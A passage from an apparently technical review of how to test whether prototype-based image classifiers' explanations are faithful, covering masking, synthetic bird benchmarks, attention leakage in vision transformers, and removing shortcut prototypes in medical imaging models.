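| VGG-16 | 15.7 | 35.5 | 7.0 |
| VGG-19 | 22.8 | 99.9 | 21.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 69.8 | 97.8 | 72.8 |

With the VGG networks, PixPNet's map recovered the similarity from a fairly small part of the image. With ResNet-50 it needed nearly three quarters of the image, even though Xu-Darme and colleagues could destroy most of a ResNet-50 similarity by blackening less than 2 per cent. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but a small region can be necessary for a match without being close to sufficient. PRP was usually the best method in the deletion test, but in the recovery test on PixPNet's ResNet-50 it needed all the pixels, slightly more than the original display did.

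Smaller receptive fields tend to lower accuracy. On bird photographs, PixPNet reached 75.3 per cent accuracy with an average receptive field of 9.7 per cent of the image, and 79.8 per cent accuracy with one of 52.5 per cent. Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only prototype model that truly localises to parts of an image. But its most accurate version, at 81.8 per cent, has a receptive field that covers the whole image, so by their own argument it doesn't localise.

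### Masks make unnatural images

Even a correctly placed mask can give a misleading result, because a photograph with a blacked-out region is unlike the usual training data and can cause the spoofing that Li and Janson describe. Xu-Darme and colleagues therefore masked at most 2 per cent of the image in their main test, but their results for the random ranking show that blacking out even a small area can have some effect.

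*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a vision transformer that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan. When the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" across the dataset. An experimenter who covered a region that a tumour prototype matched might therefore see the tumour probability fall and attribute the fall to the prototype, even though covering almost any region would have lowered it.

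Masking raised Proto-BagNet's predicted probability of drusen on healthy scans and lowered it on drusen scans. A general drift towards one class would have moved both in the same direction, so it can't explain these results. In the first step of the experiment, masking more than three quarters of the scan left the average predictions unchanged, so the mask itself seems to add little evidence. However, Djoumessi and colleagues don't say what pixel value they used for the mask, and a different value might match a prototype.

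Sridhar and colleagues review several remedies. One is to fill the masked region with realistic content, but this can introduce artefacts of its own. Another is to retrain the model on masked images, which takes a lot of compute and changes the model under test. Their own method, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and applies a small linear correction to its logits, fitted so that the model's answer on a masked image agrees with its answer on the original. This reduces the drift, but it could hide part of the effect in a removal test. If the mask covers the decisive evidence, the answer should change, whereas the correction is fitted to restore the original answer.

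### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids leaving holes in the image by using computer-generated birds. Each of its 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To remove a beak, the software redraws the scene without it, so the picture is still complete.

Such a bird would still differ from the training images if the model were trained only on complete birds. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed up to five parts at random in half of the training images. An incomplete bird may fit several species, so they counted every species that shared the remaining parts as an equally correct answer. This way, the model learns to classify birds with missing parts, and the test images resemble the training images.

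Their main removal test, single deletion, takes away one part at a time and measures how far the logit of the correct class falls. This gives a ranking of the five parts by their actual effect. They obtain a second ranking from the explanation. For ProtoPNet, they give each prototype's displayed rectangle a value equal to the prototype's contribution, and add up the values that fall on each part. The score is

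single deletion = ½ + ½ × (average rank correlation between the two rankings)

so 1 means perfect agreement, 0.5 no relation and 0 exactly opposite rankings.

Hesse and colleagues reported a score of 0.24 for ProtoPNet, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.52, and concluded that its explanations had poor correctness. A clearly negative correlation is odd, because even a useless explanation should score about 0.5. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, later found an error in the code. They corrected it, and then also replaced the rectangles with the similarity maps from which the software draws them:

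| Measure | As published | Corrected, rectangles | Corrected, similarity maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletion | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Answer stays the same when only the highlighted parts remain | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Answer changes when the highlighted parts are removed | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Unimportant parts and objects left unhighlighted | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Explanation picks out the parts specific to a class | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

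The correction reverses the main finding. Hesse and colleagues reported usable single-deletion scores for five other explanation methods on an ordinary ResNet-50, and none was above 0.59. With the corrected code, ProtoPNet, which they also built on ResNet-50, beats all five. It scores 0.83 with similarity maps, higher than any score they reported for any model.

The next two rows of the table are versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that count changed answers. Oversized rectangles can easily get impressive-looking scores on both. If the explanation highlights nearly the whole bird, keeping only the highlighted parts will preserve the answer, and removing them will change it. The similarity maps are more precise and score lower on both measures.

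ProtoPNet still does poorly on the test in the last row. Hesse and colleagues picked two other species, each sharing two different parts with the bird in the picture, and checked whether the explanation for each species gave more weight to the parts it shared. Guessing would score 0.5, so ProtoPNet's 0.56 or 0.64 is not much better than chance, whereas the same five methods on ResNet-50 scored between 0.61 and 0.98.

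Hesse and colleagues also examined 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet had matched to prototypes. Only 510 contained a part that also appeared in the prototype's own patch. By another measure, 26.3 per cent of patches touched no part, and 18.5 per cent contained four or five. When Hesse and colleagues removed background objects, the logit never fell by as much as 5 per cent, to the precision they report, so the patches that touched no part probably don't mean that the model often used the background. Some of them may show the bird's plain body, which doesn't count as a part. For the others, it is more likely that the rectangle is in the wrong place, as Xu-Darme and colleagues found in real photographs.

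Removing a part from a FunnyBird tests reliance on content more directly than any mask does, but it doesn't isolate a prototype, since several may match the same part. Redundant parts can also distort the score. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify the species, an explanation that correctly highlights both may score lower. The method also can't test a model already trained on real photographs, because the training has to include birds with missing parts.

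Researchers still use the benchmark for newer prototype models, including *ProtoQuant* (2026). *Tell me why* (2025) turns prototypes into part scores in a similar way to Opłatek and colleagues. It also proposes that every scoring sheet state what fraction of the total prediction the displayed prototypes account for.

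## Testing whether a prototype's evidence comes from the region shown

Experimenters can't redraw a real photograph of a bird without its beak, so they need other ways to check whether the evidence a model attributes to the beak came from there. Researchers call it leakage when some of that evidence comes from elsewhere in the image. Leakage can produce misleading results both in tests that remove an activation and in tests that mask a region.

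### Warnings from convolutional models

Early doubts concerned what a model treats as similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that a pair of matching patches can explain a decision only if the model scores patches as similar exactly when people see them as similar. They tested both directions of this condition on ProtoPNet with bird photographs.

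In one experiment, researchers added noise too faint for people to see, so that a prototype of a bird's head would match the stomach better than the head. For each of 200 photographs that the model classified correctly, they tried to make any of the five most active prototypes match a different place. With a ResNet-18 extractor, they succeeded for 99.5 per cent of the photographs. Training the model on images with similar noise reduced this to 34.0 per cent, but accuracy fell from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent. The researchers used an optimiser to design the noise, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the displays are wrong on ordinary photographs.

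The other experiment is closer to what could happen by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as JPEG files before training, which leaves faint artefacts. The ResNet-18 model then classified 80.19 per cent of test photographs correctly when they were compressed the same way, but only 44.75 per cent of the originals. It had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Users would still see one bird's head beside another, with no sign that the match depended partly on compression. Masking the head wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the artefacts are in the same region as the head.

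Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether a prototype's activation depends only on the pixels inside the box shown to users. For each bird photograph, they took the most active prototype, drew its box, and searched for changes to the pixels outside the box that would lower the activation as much as possible. For ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 extractor, these changes lowered the activation by 23.7 per cent on average and reduced the model's accuracy from 76.4 to 68.2 per cent.

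This is a worst case, so it doesn't mean that 23.7 per cent of the evidence normally comes from outside the box. The fall in activation is also a poor way to compare models. In TesNet, activation fell by only 3.4 per cent, which Sacha and colleagues attribute mainly to its different similarity formula, but accuracy still fell by 5.8 points. In ProtoTree, activation fell by 6.5 per cent and accuracy by 12.1 points.

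They also reduced the problem through training. They ran each training image through the network a second time with only the highlighted region visible, and penalised any change in the prototype's similarities. They then covered random rectangles of the training images with noise or grey. Together, these changes reduced ProtoPNet's fall in activation from 23.7 to 1.7 per cent. Covering random rectangles alone reduced the fall to 5.0 per cent and raised ordinary accuracy to 78.6 per cent, so a model can depend less on the surroundings without becoming less accurate.

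### How self-attention mixes regions

In a convolutional network, the receptive field limits how much of the image outside the region shown can influence the prototype's evidence. A vision transformer has no such limit. It cuts the image into small square patches and represents each patch by a token, which is a list of numbers. In every block, self-attention updates each token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. After a few blocks, a token at the position of the head also holds information about the wings, the tail and the background. Prototype models built on transformers usually take the evidence for the head from the tokens at that position.

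As a simplified example, suppose a bird's head provides 5 units of evidence for a species and its wing provides 1. In each block, the head and wing tokens each keep 70 per cent of their own content and take 30 per cent from the other. After two blocks, each token is 58 per cent its own original content and 42 per cent the other's. With a linear last layer, the scoring sheet therefore lists 0.58 × 5 + 0.42 × 1 = 3.32 units for the head and 2.68 for the wing.

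The two contributions add up to the logit, 6. But removing the wing from the image would lower the logit by 1 rather than 2.68, and removing the head would lower it by 5 rather than 3.32. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) points out that contributions summing exactly to the logit prove nothing by themselves, because any linear last layer has this property, however much the regions were mixed beforehand.

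### Encoding each region in isolation

Tomczyk and colleagues propose an audit that prevents the mixing. They run the patches of one explained region through the transformer without any other patches. Each region has its own copy of the few extra tokens that the transformer uses to collect information about the whole image. They delete the other patches' tokens instead of painting over the patches, because a painted patch would still produce a token that could influence the rest. They repeat this for each region and classify the image from the resulting evidence.

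They first ran the audit on trained models without changing the weights. They then retrained the last blocks and the final classification layers on isolated regions, to see how much accuracy each design could recover. ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT adapt ProtoPNet's approach to transformers. PDiscoFormer and a model by Zhu and colleagues (2025) divide the object into a fixed set of parts. SOP, short for "sum of parts", chooses new groups of patches for every image and already encodes each group separately. IsoPartFormer is Tomczyk and colleagues' own model, which they trained with isolated parts. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the photographs of 200 bird species in the CUB dataset:

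| Model | Original | Isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6 (full attention) | – | 91.9 |

Guessing would give 0.5 per cent accuracy, so ProtoViT kept almost none of its accuracy. Every other model except SOP lost at least 32 percentage points. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that these classifiers depend heavily on evidence that their explanations don't show.

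The first drop probably overstates that dependence. A model trained on whole images hasn't been trained to classify them from separate groups of tokens, so isolation can lower its accuracy because the input is unfamiliar as well as because information is missing. Even SOP, which already encodes its groups separately, lost 5 points. Retraining gives some idea of how much the unfamiliar input matters. PDiscoFormer regained 29.2 of the 32.9 points it had lost, so its isolated regions contain nearly enough information to identify the species. The original PDiscoFormer may still have used leaked evidence that it didn't need.

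After retraining, SOP was 7.4 points above its original accuracy on birds, and its accuracy on car photographs rose from 14.6 to 64.2 per cent. Isolation can't explain these gains. Tomczyk and colleagues retrained each model with either its original procedure or their own, whichever worked better, so part of the recovery may be due to better training. Retraining every model by the same procedure with full attention would have given a fairer baseline. On the other hand, complete retraining might have recovered more accuracy, because the early blocks stayed unchanged and were still adapted to whole images.

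ProtoViT's result also depends on the size of its regions. Its prototypes match small neighbourhoods of patches, which may contain too little of the bird to identify it. When Tomczyk and colleagues used the larger parts from their own model as the regions, ProtoViT reached 44.8 per cent. They cite this as evidence that the fall in accuracy isn't an artefact of their method. It suggests that isolation alone doesn't reduce the model to chance, but it also means that much of the fall to 0.7 per cent came from how little each region contained. Still, ProtoViT shows its users the small regions, and these seem far from sufficient to explain its answers.

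Tomczyk and colleagues ran ProtoPNet, ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT on CaiT-XXS, a small transformer. The original ProtoPNet was convolutional. The three models that recovered best, PDiscoFormer, SOP and Zhu and colleagues' model, all used a larger transformer. The differences between the two groups may therefore reflect the transformer as well as the design, and a ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 may not show the same 40-point drop.

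### Evidence that remains without its region

Tomczyk and colleagues also measured leakage by changing pixels and running the complete model, which avoids the unfamiliar sets of tokens. They write *e*ₙ for the evidence that the model reports for region *n*, and compute two quantities:

cross-part conflation = Σ | *e*ₙ(only region *n* visible) − *e*ₙ(whole image) | / Σ | *e*ₙ(whole image) |

retained evidence = Σ | *e*ₙ(only region *n* removed) | / Σ | *e*ₙ(whole image) |

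Both sums run over all the regions. Conflation measures how much the evidence for a region changes when the other regions are missing, and it is zero if each region's evidence depends on that region alone. Retained evidence measures how much evidence a model still assigns to a region after its pixels are removed.

In the example with the head and wing, keeping only the head lowers the head prototype's evidence from 3.32 to 2.90, and keeping only the wing lowers the wing prototype's evidence from 2.68 to 0.58. Conflation is therefore (0.42 + 2.10) / 6, or 42 per cent. Removing the head leaves the head prototype with 0.42 of evidence from the wing, and removing the wing leaves the wing prototype with 2.10 from the head, so retained evidence is also 42 per cent. The two measures always agree if the evidence is a simple mixture and a blank region provides none.

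They disagree a good deal in the experiment. The table gives the results in per cent for 200 bird photographs, with the removed pixels replaced by an average colour:

| Model | Cross-part conflation | Retained evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 49.0 | 83.7 |
| ProtoPFormer | 33.9 | 83.7 |
| ProtoViT | 9.8 | 82.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | 42.8 | 66.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 20.7 | 85.6 |
| SOP | 1.7 | 11.6 |
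| IsoPartFormer, full attention | 20.4 | 86.0 |
| IsoPartFormer | 0.0 | 5.9 |

Tomczyk and colleagues repeated the test, replacing the pixels with blurred versions or with noise. Across all three replacements, the first five models had conflation of 8 to 52 per cent and retained 62 to 108 per cent of a region's evidence after its pixels were replaced. A figure above 100 per cent means that the model assigned more evidence to the regions after the replacement than before.

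Tomczyk and colleagues infer that the retained evidence must come from the rest of the image. ProtoViT's figures make this less certain, because its evidence changes little whether the region or everything else is removed. One explanation is that the head alone and the rest of the bird alone are each enough to identify the species, and attention lets the head's tokens draw on whichever is visible, which would be leakage. The other is that the score has a high floor and stays similar whatever the image contains, which wouldn't be leakage. The original ProtoPNet has such a floor, since its activations never reach zero. Measuring the evidence on a blank image would help to separate the two explanations, because only the floor would remain.

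For IsoPartFormer, a floor can't explain much of the retained evidence. The version with full attention retained 86.0 per cent of the evidence and the isolated version retained 5.9 per cent, although both use the same parts and scoring formula. Attention between parts must cause most of that difference. This makes it more plausible that leakage also explains much of the retained evidence in the other models, but doesn't establish how much.

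The isolated version always retained some evidence, even though none can leak in from other parts, so what remained must have come from the altered region itself. Blurring the pixels left 18.8 per cent of the evidence, presumably because a blurred bird's head keeps its general colour. Retained evidence is therefore best judged against this kind of baseline rather than against zero.

The audit also shows why other checks on prototype displays aren't enough. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) defined a consistency score, the share of prototypes that match the same body part in most images of their class. They also defined a stability score, the share of images in which a prototype still matches the same body part despite added noise. Zhu and colleagues' model had the highest scores of those that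 Tomczyk and colleagues compared with their own, 63.0 for consistency and 79.3 for stability. Yet it retained 85.6 per cent of a part's evidence after the part was removed, which shows that a prototype can match the same part consistently and still draw on the rest of the bird.

### Predicting the effect of a removal

IsoPartFormer finds the object in the image and divides it into six parts without human labels. It encodes each part separately and compares the resulting vector with one prototype per class for that part. For class *c* and part *k*, the contribution to the logit is

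*z* = *s* · *w*ₖ · (cosine similarity to the prototype − 1)

where *s* is a learned scale and *w*ₖ is the part's share of the object's area. A perfect match contributes zero and any other match lowers the logit, so a single contribution is hard to interpret. The explanation therefore subtracts the average contribution of the same part to the next three classes. If the head contributes −0.4 to the predicted class and an average of −1.4 to the next three, users see +1.0.

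Isolation also removes legitimate information about how parts go together. IsoPartFormer restores some of it with up to 15 additional terms, one for each pair of parts. The transformer's last blocks process the two parts together, and the explanation attributes the result to the pair. However, the model uses the whole object to set each part's boundaries, so its guarantee covers only the evidence computed from a part after those boundaries are fixed.

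Tomczyk and colleagues then tested whether a part's claimed contribution predicts the effect of removing that part from the image. On 200 bird photographs, the rank correlation between the claimed contribution and the actual effect was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer, 0.34 for PDiscoFormer, 0.23 for Zhu and colleagues' model, 0.17 for ProtoPNet, 0.14 for ProtoPFormer and 0.11 for ProtoViT.

IsoPartFormer's high correlation of 0.94 largely follows from its design, so it mainly confirms that the model works as intended. Painting over the head region can't change the evidence for the wing, so the effect on the logit comes only from the head's own term and the pairs that include the head. The other models' low correlations are more informative because nothing guaranteed them. They may still make the explanations look worse than they are, because redundant parts and unnatural-looking edits to the images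 can both distort the measured effects.

Tomczyk and colleagues also removed parts in order of claimed contribution and compared the effect with removing them in random order. The models differed less on this measure, with gains over random order of 15.7 points for IsoPartFormer, 12.0 for PDiscoFormer and 10.7 for ProtoPNet. The explanations from PDiscoFormer and ProtoPNet therefore do identify influential regions, even though they predict the size of each region's effect badly.

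SOP had a correlation of only 0.04, despite its low conflation and retained evidence. Low leakage is therefore not enough for an explanation to predict the effect of a removal. SOP chooses its groups separately for each image and may well choose different ones when part of the image is removed, in which case the original contributions would describe groups that no longer exist.

The most convincing evidence that attention causes the problem comes from versions of IsoPartFormer itself, since they share the same large transformer:

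| Version | Accuracy on birds (%) | Cross-part conflation (%) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained transformer unchanged, full attention | 89.9 | 8.2 | 0.53 |
| Pretrained transformer unchanged, isolated parts | 89.2 | 0.0 | 0.85 |
| Last blocks trained, full attention | 92.6 | 20.4 | 0.31 |
| Last blocks trained, isolated parts | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.90 |

The first two versions have no pairs and less refined parts, so the clearest comparisons are between the first and second rows and between the third and fourth. In both cases, isolation removed the conflation and greatly improved faithfulness, but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Training with full attention seems to have made the model use more leaked evidence. The finished model, shown in the last row, has a faithfulness of 0.90 here but 0.94 in the comparison with other models, possibly because the two figures come from different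 samples or definitions. The gap is too small to affect the comparison with 0.34, but it is a reason not to put much weight on the second decimal place.

Tomczyk and colleagues also replaced a part of an image with the same part from an image of another class. Unlike removal, this leaves no blank region. On datasets of similar-looking classes such as bird species, the new part's evidence favoured the class it came from in 57 to 80 per cent of cases and the original image's class in at most 0.5 per cent. The terms for the other parts changed by no more than 0.044. If evidence had leaked from the unchanged parts, the new part's evidence should have favoured the original class much more often.

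Isolation made IsoPartFormer 0.7 to 3.2 points less accurate on birds, aircraft and cars than the same model with full attention. Across 11 datasets, IsoPartFormer averaged 94.3 per cent, compared with 93.7 for Zhu and colleagues' original model, which allows leakage, but it used a much larger transformer. With one the same size as theirs, it averaged 93.0 per cent, so the claim that isolation requires no loss of accuracy depends partly on the larger transformer.

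The study is a preprint, and its authors designed both the audit and the model that does best in it. IsoPartFormer passes the leakage tests by construction, so an independent team should repeat them on the other models, ideally including the original convolutional ProtoPNet. The comparison within IsoPartFormer is less open to this objection, because poorly chosen settings for a competitor couldn't have produced its result.

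### How much leaked information is available

A prototype model can use leaked evidence only if the tokens for one region contain information about others. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information the tokens of pretrained transformers contain before a prototype model is added. They call the effect metonymy, after the figure of speech in which something associated with a thing stands for it, because the tokens of one part come to stand for the whole object.

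They divided birds and faces into parts and computed a vector for each part in two ways. Late masking lets the transformer process the whole image, then averages the tokens at the part's position, which is roughly how most prototype and part-based models work. Early masking blocks attention between parts from the first layer onwards, which isolates each part much as Tomczyk and colleagues do.

Aniraj and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on each part's vector to predict visible attributes, such as the colour of a bird's bill. They measured its success by average precision, which is 1 when the classifier ranks every image with the attribute above every image without it. Their part specificity is

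(average precision using the part that has the attribute) − (average precision using other parts)

A value near zero means that the vector for the wing predicts the colour of the bill almost as well as the vector for the head does. This alone wouldn't prove leakage, because birds with a particular wing often have a particular bill. Early masking provides the control, because an isolated wing can predict the bill only through these real correlations. Any difference between the two ways of masking must therefore be due to the mixing of tokens.

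| Pretrained transformer | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

Early masking gave higher specificity for all seven transformers that Aniraj and colleagues tested both ways. They describe the increase as around threefold on birds and tenfold on faces, but the seven models' ratios average 2.2 and 8.5, and MAE's specificity on birds hardly changed. The smaller increase on birds would be expected if the colours of a bird's parts are closely related, since wearing a hat has little to do with whether someone is smiling.

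These results show that a part's tokens contain information about other parts, but not that any particular classifier uses it. A linear classifier trained to predict bill colour from the wing's tokens may rely on information that a wing prototype does not use. Tomczyk and colleagues' pixel tests complement these results by examining what a classifier actually uses.

Aniraj and colleagues also examined chest X-rays. For each disease, they found the part whose vector gave the highest score and checked whether it overlapped the area a radiologist had marked. With RAD-DINO, a transformer trained on chest X-rays, the part overlapped the marked area in 53 per cent of cases with late masking and 62 per cent with early masking. Both versions used the same division into parts, so the improvement came from isolating the vectors.

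They then trained a two-stage model that learns the parts in the first stage and encodes them in isolation in the second. Its overlap was 76 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for a model with only the first stage. This comparison is less reliable because any overlap counted, however small, and the two-stage model learned larger parts, which are more likely to touch the marked area by chance. A stricter measure of overlap would have been better. The single-stage model often concentrated on the left lung, while the two-stage model also covered the right.

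Using only isolated evidence made the two-stage model less accurate. Its average precision fell from 72.0 to 63.5 per cent on faces, but only from 34.7 to 34.2 on birds. On X-rays, a score for separating patients with and without each disease fell from 87.6 to 81.0 per cent. The model was also slower, processing 143 images a second instead of 310. Aniraj and colleagues recovered the accuracy by adding the logits of the two stages, which raised the X-ray score to 88.4. They argue that the design therefore needn't compromise between accuracy and interpretability. But the first stage still processes the whole image, so evidence can leak between regions in the combined model, and the guarantee about where the evidence comes from applies only to the version that scored 81.0 on X-rays.

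## Removing unwanted prototypes with and without refitting

Isolating the regions of an image shows where a prototype's evidence comes from, but that evidence may still be something the model shouldn't use. For example, a prototype of a colour chart beside a skin lesion can match exactly the pixels it highlights and still be a shortcut. Deleting such a prototype to correct the model also tests whether the model relies on it. Researchers often then refit the remaining weights or retrain the whole network to keep the corrected model working, but this changes what the test measures.

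### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) trained PIP-Net on a public collection of skin-lesion photographs with a known shortcut. Coloured patches, which are colour-calibration charts, appear in half of the photographs of benign lesions but in none of those of malignant lesions.

Using existing outlines of the patches, they counted a prototype as patch-related if at least 20 per cent of its matches overlapped a patch. They found 43 such prototypes and set their weights to zero, without refitting. This reduced the number of prototypes in use from 113 to 75, so a few of the 43 presumably had no weight to begin with. They also tested the model on malignant photographs with a coloured patch pasted in. The table gives the accuracy in per cent:

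| Test photographs | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| All original photographs | 94.1 | 93.5 |
| Benign, with a patch | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Benign, without a patch | 95.6 | 93.8 |
| Malignant | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Malignant, with a patch pasted in | 9.1 | 65.7 |

Pasting in a patch lowered accuracy on malignant lesions by 57.9 points before the removal and by 3.6 points afterwards. For one of these photographs, the removal reduced the benign score from 271.7 to 0.2, while the malignant score stayed at 48.1.

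Without the pasted patches, the same removal would have suggested that the model hardly used these prototypes. Accuracy on the original photographs fell by only 0.6 points, and the model still classified nearly all benign lesions with a patch correctly, even though the average number of prototypes found in them dropped from 13.6 to 2.6. In one example, the benign score fell by 74 per cent, from 184.5 to 48.5, but the malignant score was zero, so the prediction stayed benign. A removal test on ordinary images can therefore miss a strong dependence on a shortcut if the shortcut and the real evidence always support the same answer, so the experimenter needs images in which they conflict.

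A general shift towards "malignant" probably doesn't explain the recovery from 9.1 to 65.7 per cent. Removing any evidence for "benign" makes "malignant" more likely, but a shift that large should also have caused many errors on benign lesions, and accuracy on those without a patch fell by only 1.8 points. This small loss does show that the removal wasn't perfectly targeted, since removing a prototype that matched only coloured patches would not have affected photographs without them. The 20 per cent criterion allows a prototype to match other things most of the time.

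Nauta and colleagues found a less clear-cut case in hip X-rays from a Dutch hospital. Of the 42 prototypes that supported the fracture class, 20 were active only on one type of view, which hospital staff take in the emergency room when a patient can't move. Immobile patients very often have a hip fracture, so the view predicts the label. When Nauta and colleagues disabled the prototypes for this view, the model had no evidence left for either class on about half of the images of that type, and gave both classes a score of zero.

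The removal doesn't show whether that evidence was a shortcut. A fracture looks different from different angles, so a prototype might be active only on this view because it matches how the fracture looks from that angle. A camera angle can't be pasted into an X-ray, but a similar test could use emergency-room images of immobile patients who turned out to have no fracture. If the prototypes were just as active on those images, they would be responding to the view.

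Deciding what counts as a shortcut also takes medical knowledge. In the University of Twente's *developing ai that doctors can trust*, the researcher van Keulen describes a fracture model that relied on wrinkled skin because over 90 per cent of the X-rays of elderly people showed fractures. He calls this non-medical reasoning. But when Nauta and colleagues found a hip prototype that might respond to signs of arthritis, which also become more common with age, they considered it a plausible indicator of fracture. A removal test can measure how much the model uses either feature, but not whether that use is medically justified.

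Correcting a model this way requires users to recognise what its prototypes represent, and later studies suggest that they often can't. Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024), in *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, tested PIP-Net and two other prototype models on mammograms. The models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, but too many prototypes lay outside the abnormal regions or mixed different abnormalities. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) also reports that PIP-Net gave meaningful predictions for only two of 14 labels on chest X-rays.

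### Retraining the network to forget a shortcut

Disabling a prototype leaves the feature extractor unchanged, so further training can teach the model the same shortcut again. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, point out that Proto-Trex, which lets users delete and replace prototypes, has this problem. Their method, ProtoPDebug, retrains a ProtoPNet with a penalty for relearning the shortcut.

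For each prototype, the user sees the training images on which it is most active. If the highlighted region shows a shortcut, the software cuts it out and adds it to a list of forbidden patches. Users can also mark good patches for the model to keep. The network then trains on a new objective:

new objective = ProtoPNet's objective + λ₁*F* − λ₂*R*

*F* is the highest activation between any prototype of a class and any patch forbidden for that class, averaged over the classes. *R* is the average of the lowest activation between a class's prototypes and its good patches. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two terms. Minimising the objective pushes prototypes away from forbidden patches and towards good ones. The user then inspects the new prototypes, and the process repeats until none of them shows a shortcut.

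In one experiment on photographs of five bird species, Bontempelli and colleagues added a coloured square to the training images of three species, using a different colour for each, and left the test images unchanged. The original ProtoPNet learned the squares and did much worse on the test images than a ProtoPNet trained without them. ProtoPDebug matched the ProtoPNet trained without squares when given one forbidden example of each square. An earlier method, IAIA-BL, penalises prototypes for matching pixels that people have marked as irrelevant. It still did worse, even with these markings on every training image.

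The conference version of *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2023) describes an experiment on five bird species for which ProtoPNet depended heavily on the natural background. In each round, ten crowd workers judged whether the prototypes showed a bird or only background. In the first round, some prototypes showed branches or sky. Retraining eliminated most of these, but for one species a new prototype showed the sea. After two rounds of correction, the workers accepted all the prototypes, and the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) had risen from 0.56 to 0.69.

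The third experiment tested COVID-19 detection in chest X-rays, where the shortcuts came from annotations and from how hospitals had taken the images. The test images came from different collections than the training images, so shortcuts specific to the training collections helped little. Retraining raised the F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54. The corrected model may still have been poor, because the test set had 597 positive and 1,147 negative images, and if the score refers to the COVID class alone, calling every image positive would give 0.51.

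These experiments show that a network can learn the task without the forbidden patches, and the test scores suggest that it generalises better without them. The experiments don't measure how much the original network depended on any one prototype, because retraining changes the feature extractor, the prototypes and the last layer together. If the training images contain several shortcuts, retraining on them can also lead the network from a forbidden shortcut to another, as when the sea appeared after branches and sky were removed.

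### The set of near-equally good last layers

Donnelly and colleagues' method, Proto-RSet, is a middle option between disabling prototypes and retraining the whole network. It keeps the feature extractor and the prototypes fixed and changes only the last layer. Usually many different last layers classify the training images about equally well. Statisticians call a set of nearly equally good models a Rashomon set.

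Proto-RSet begins by finding the weights **w*** with the lowest training loss. The loss *L* is high when the model gives the correct classes a low probability, and it includes a small penalty on large weights. Every last layer whose loss is at most 10 per cent above the minimum counts as near-equally good. Computing this set exactly would be difficult, so Donnelly and colleagues use the fact that a smooth function is shaped like a bowl near its minimum:

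*L*(**w**) ≈ *L*(**w***) + ½ (**w** − **w***)ᵀ **H** (**w** − **w***)

Here **H** is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its diagonal entries describe how sharply the loss curves upwards when one weight changes, and its other entries describe how the effects of changing two weights interact. The formula has no first-order term because the slope is zero at the minimum. The weights that keep the loss below the limit form an ellipsoid centred on **w***, which is long in directions where the loss rises slowly and short where it rises quickly.

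Donnelly and colleagues keep **H** manageable by allowing each prototype a weight only to its own class. With ten prototypes in each of 200 classes, this reduces **H** from 400,000 rows to 2,000. They report that its size falls from 5.12 terabytes to 128 megabytes, but they seem to have counted bits as bytes. At four bytes per number, it falls from 0.64 terabytes to 16 megabytes.

Removing prototype *j* means requiring that *w*ⱼ = 0. This condition defines a plane, or a hyperplane when there are more than three weights. If the plane cuts through the ellipsoid, the points where they meet are near-equally good last layers that don't use the prototype. These points form a smaller ellipsoid, so the user can remove another prototype in the same way. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, the software warns the user that no last layer can stay within the limit without the prototype.

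### What a removal costs

The bowl formula also gives the increase in training loss from a removal, with and without refitting. If **d** is the change in the weights from **w***, the loss increases by ½ **d**ᵀ**Hd**.

Plain removal changes *w*ⱼ to zero and leaves the other weights alone. The only non-zero entry of **d** is then *d*ⱼ = −*w*ⱼ, so

cost of plain removal = ½ *H*ⱼⱼ *w*ⱼ²

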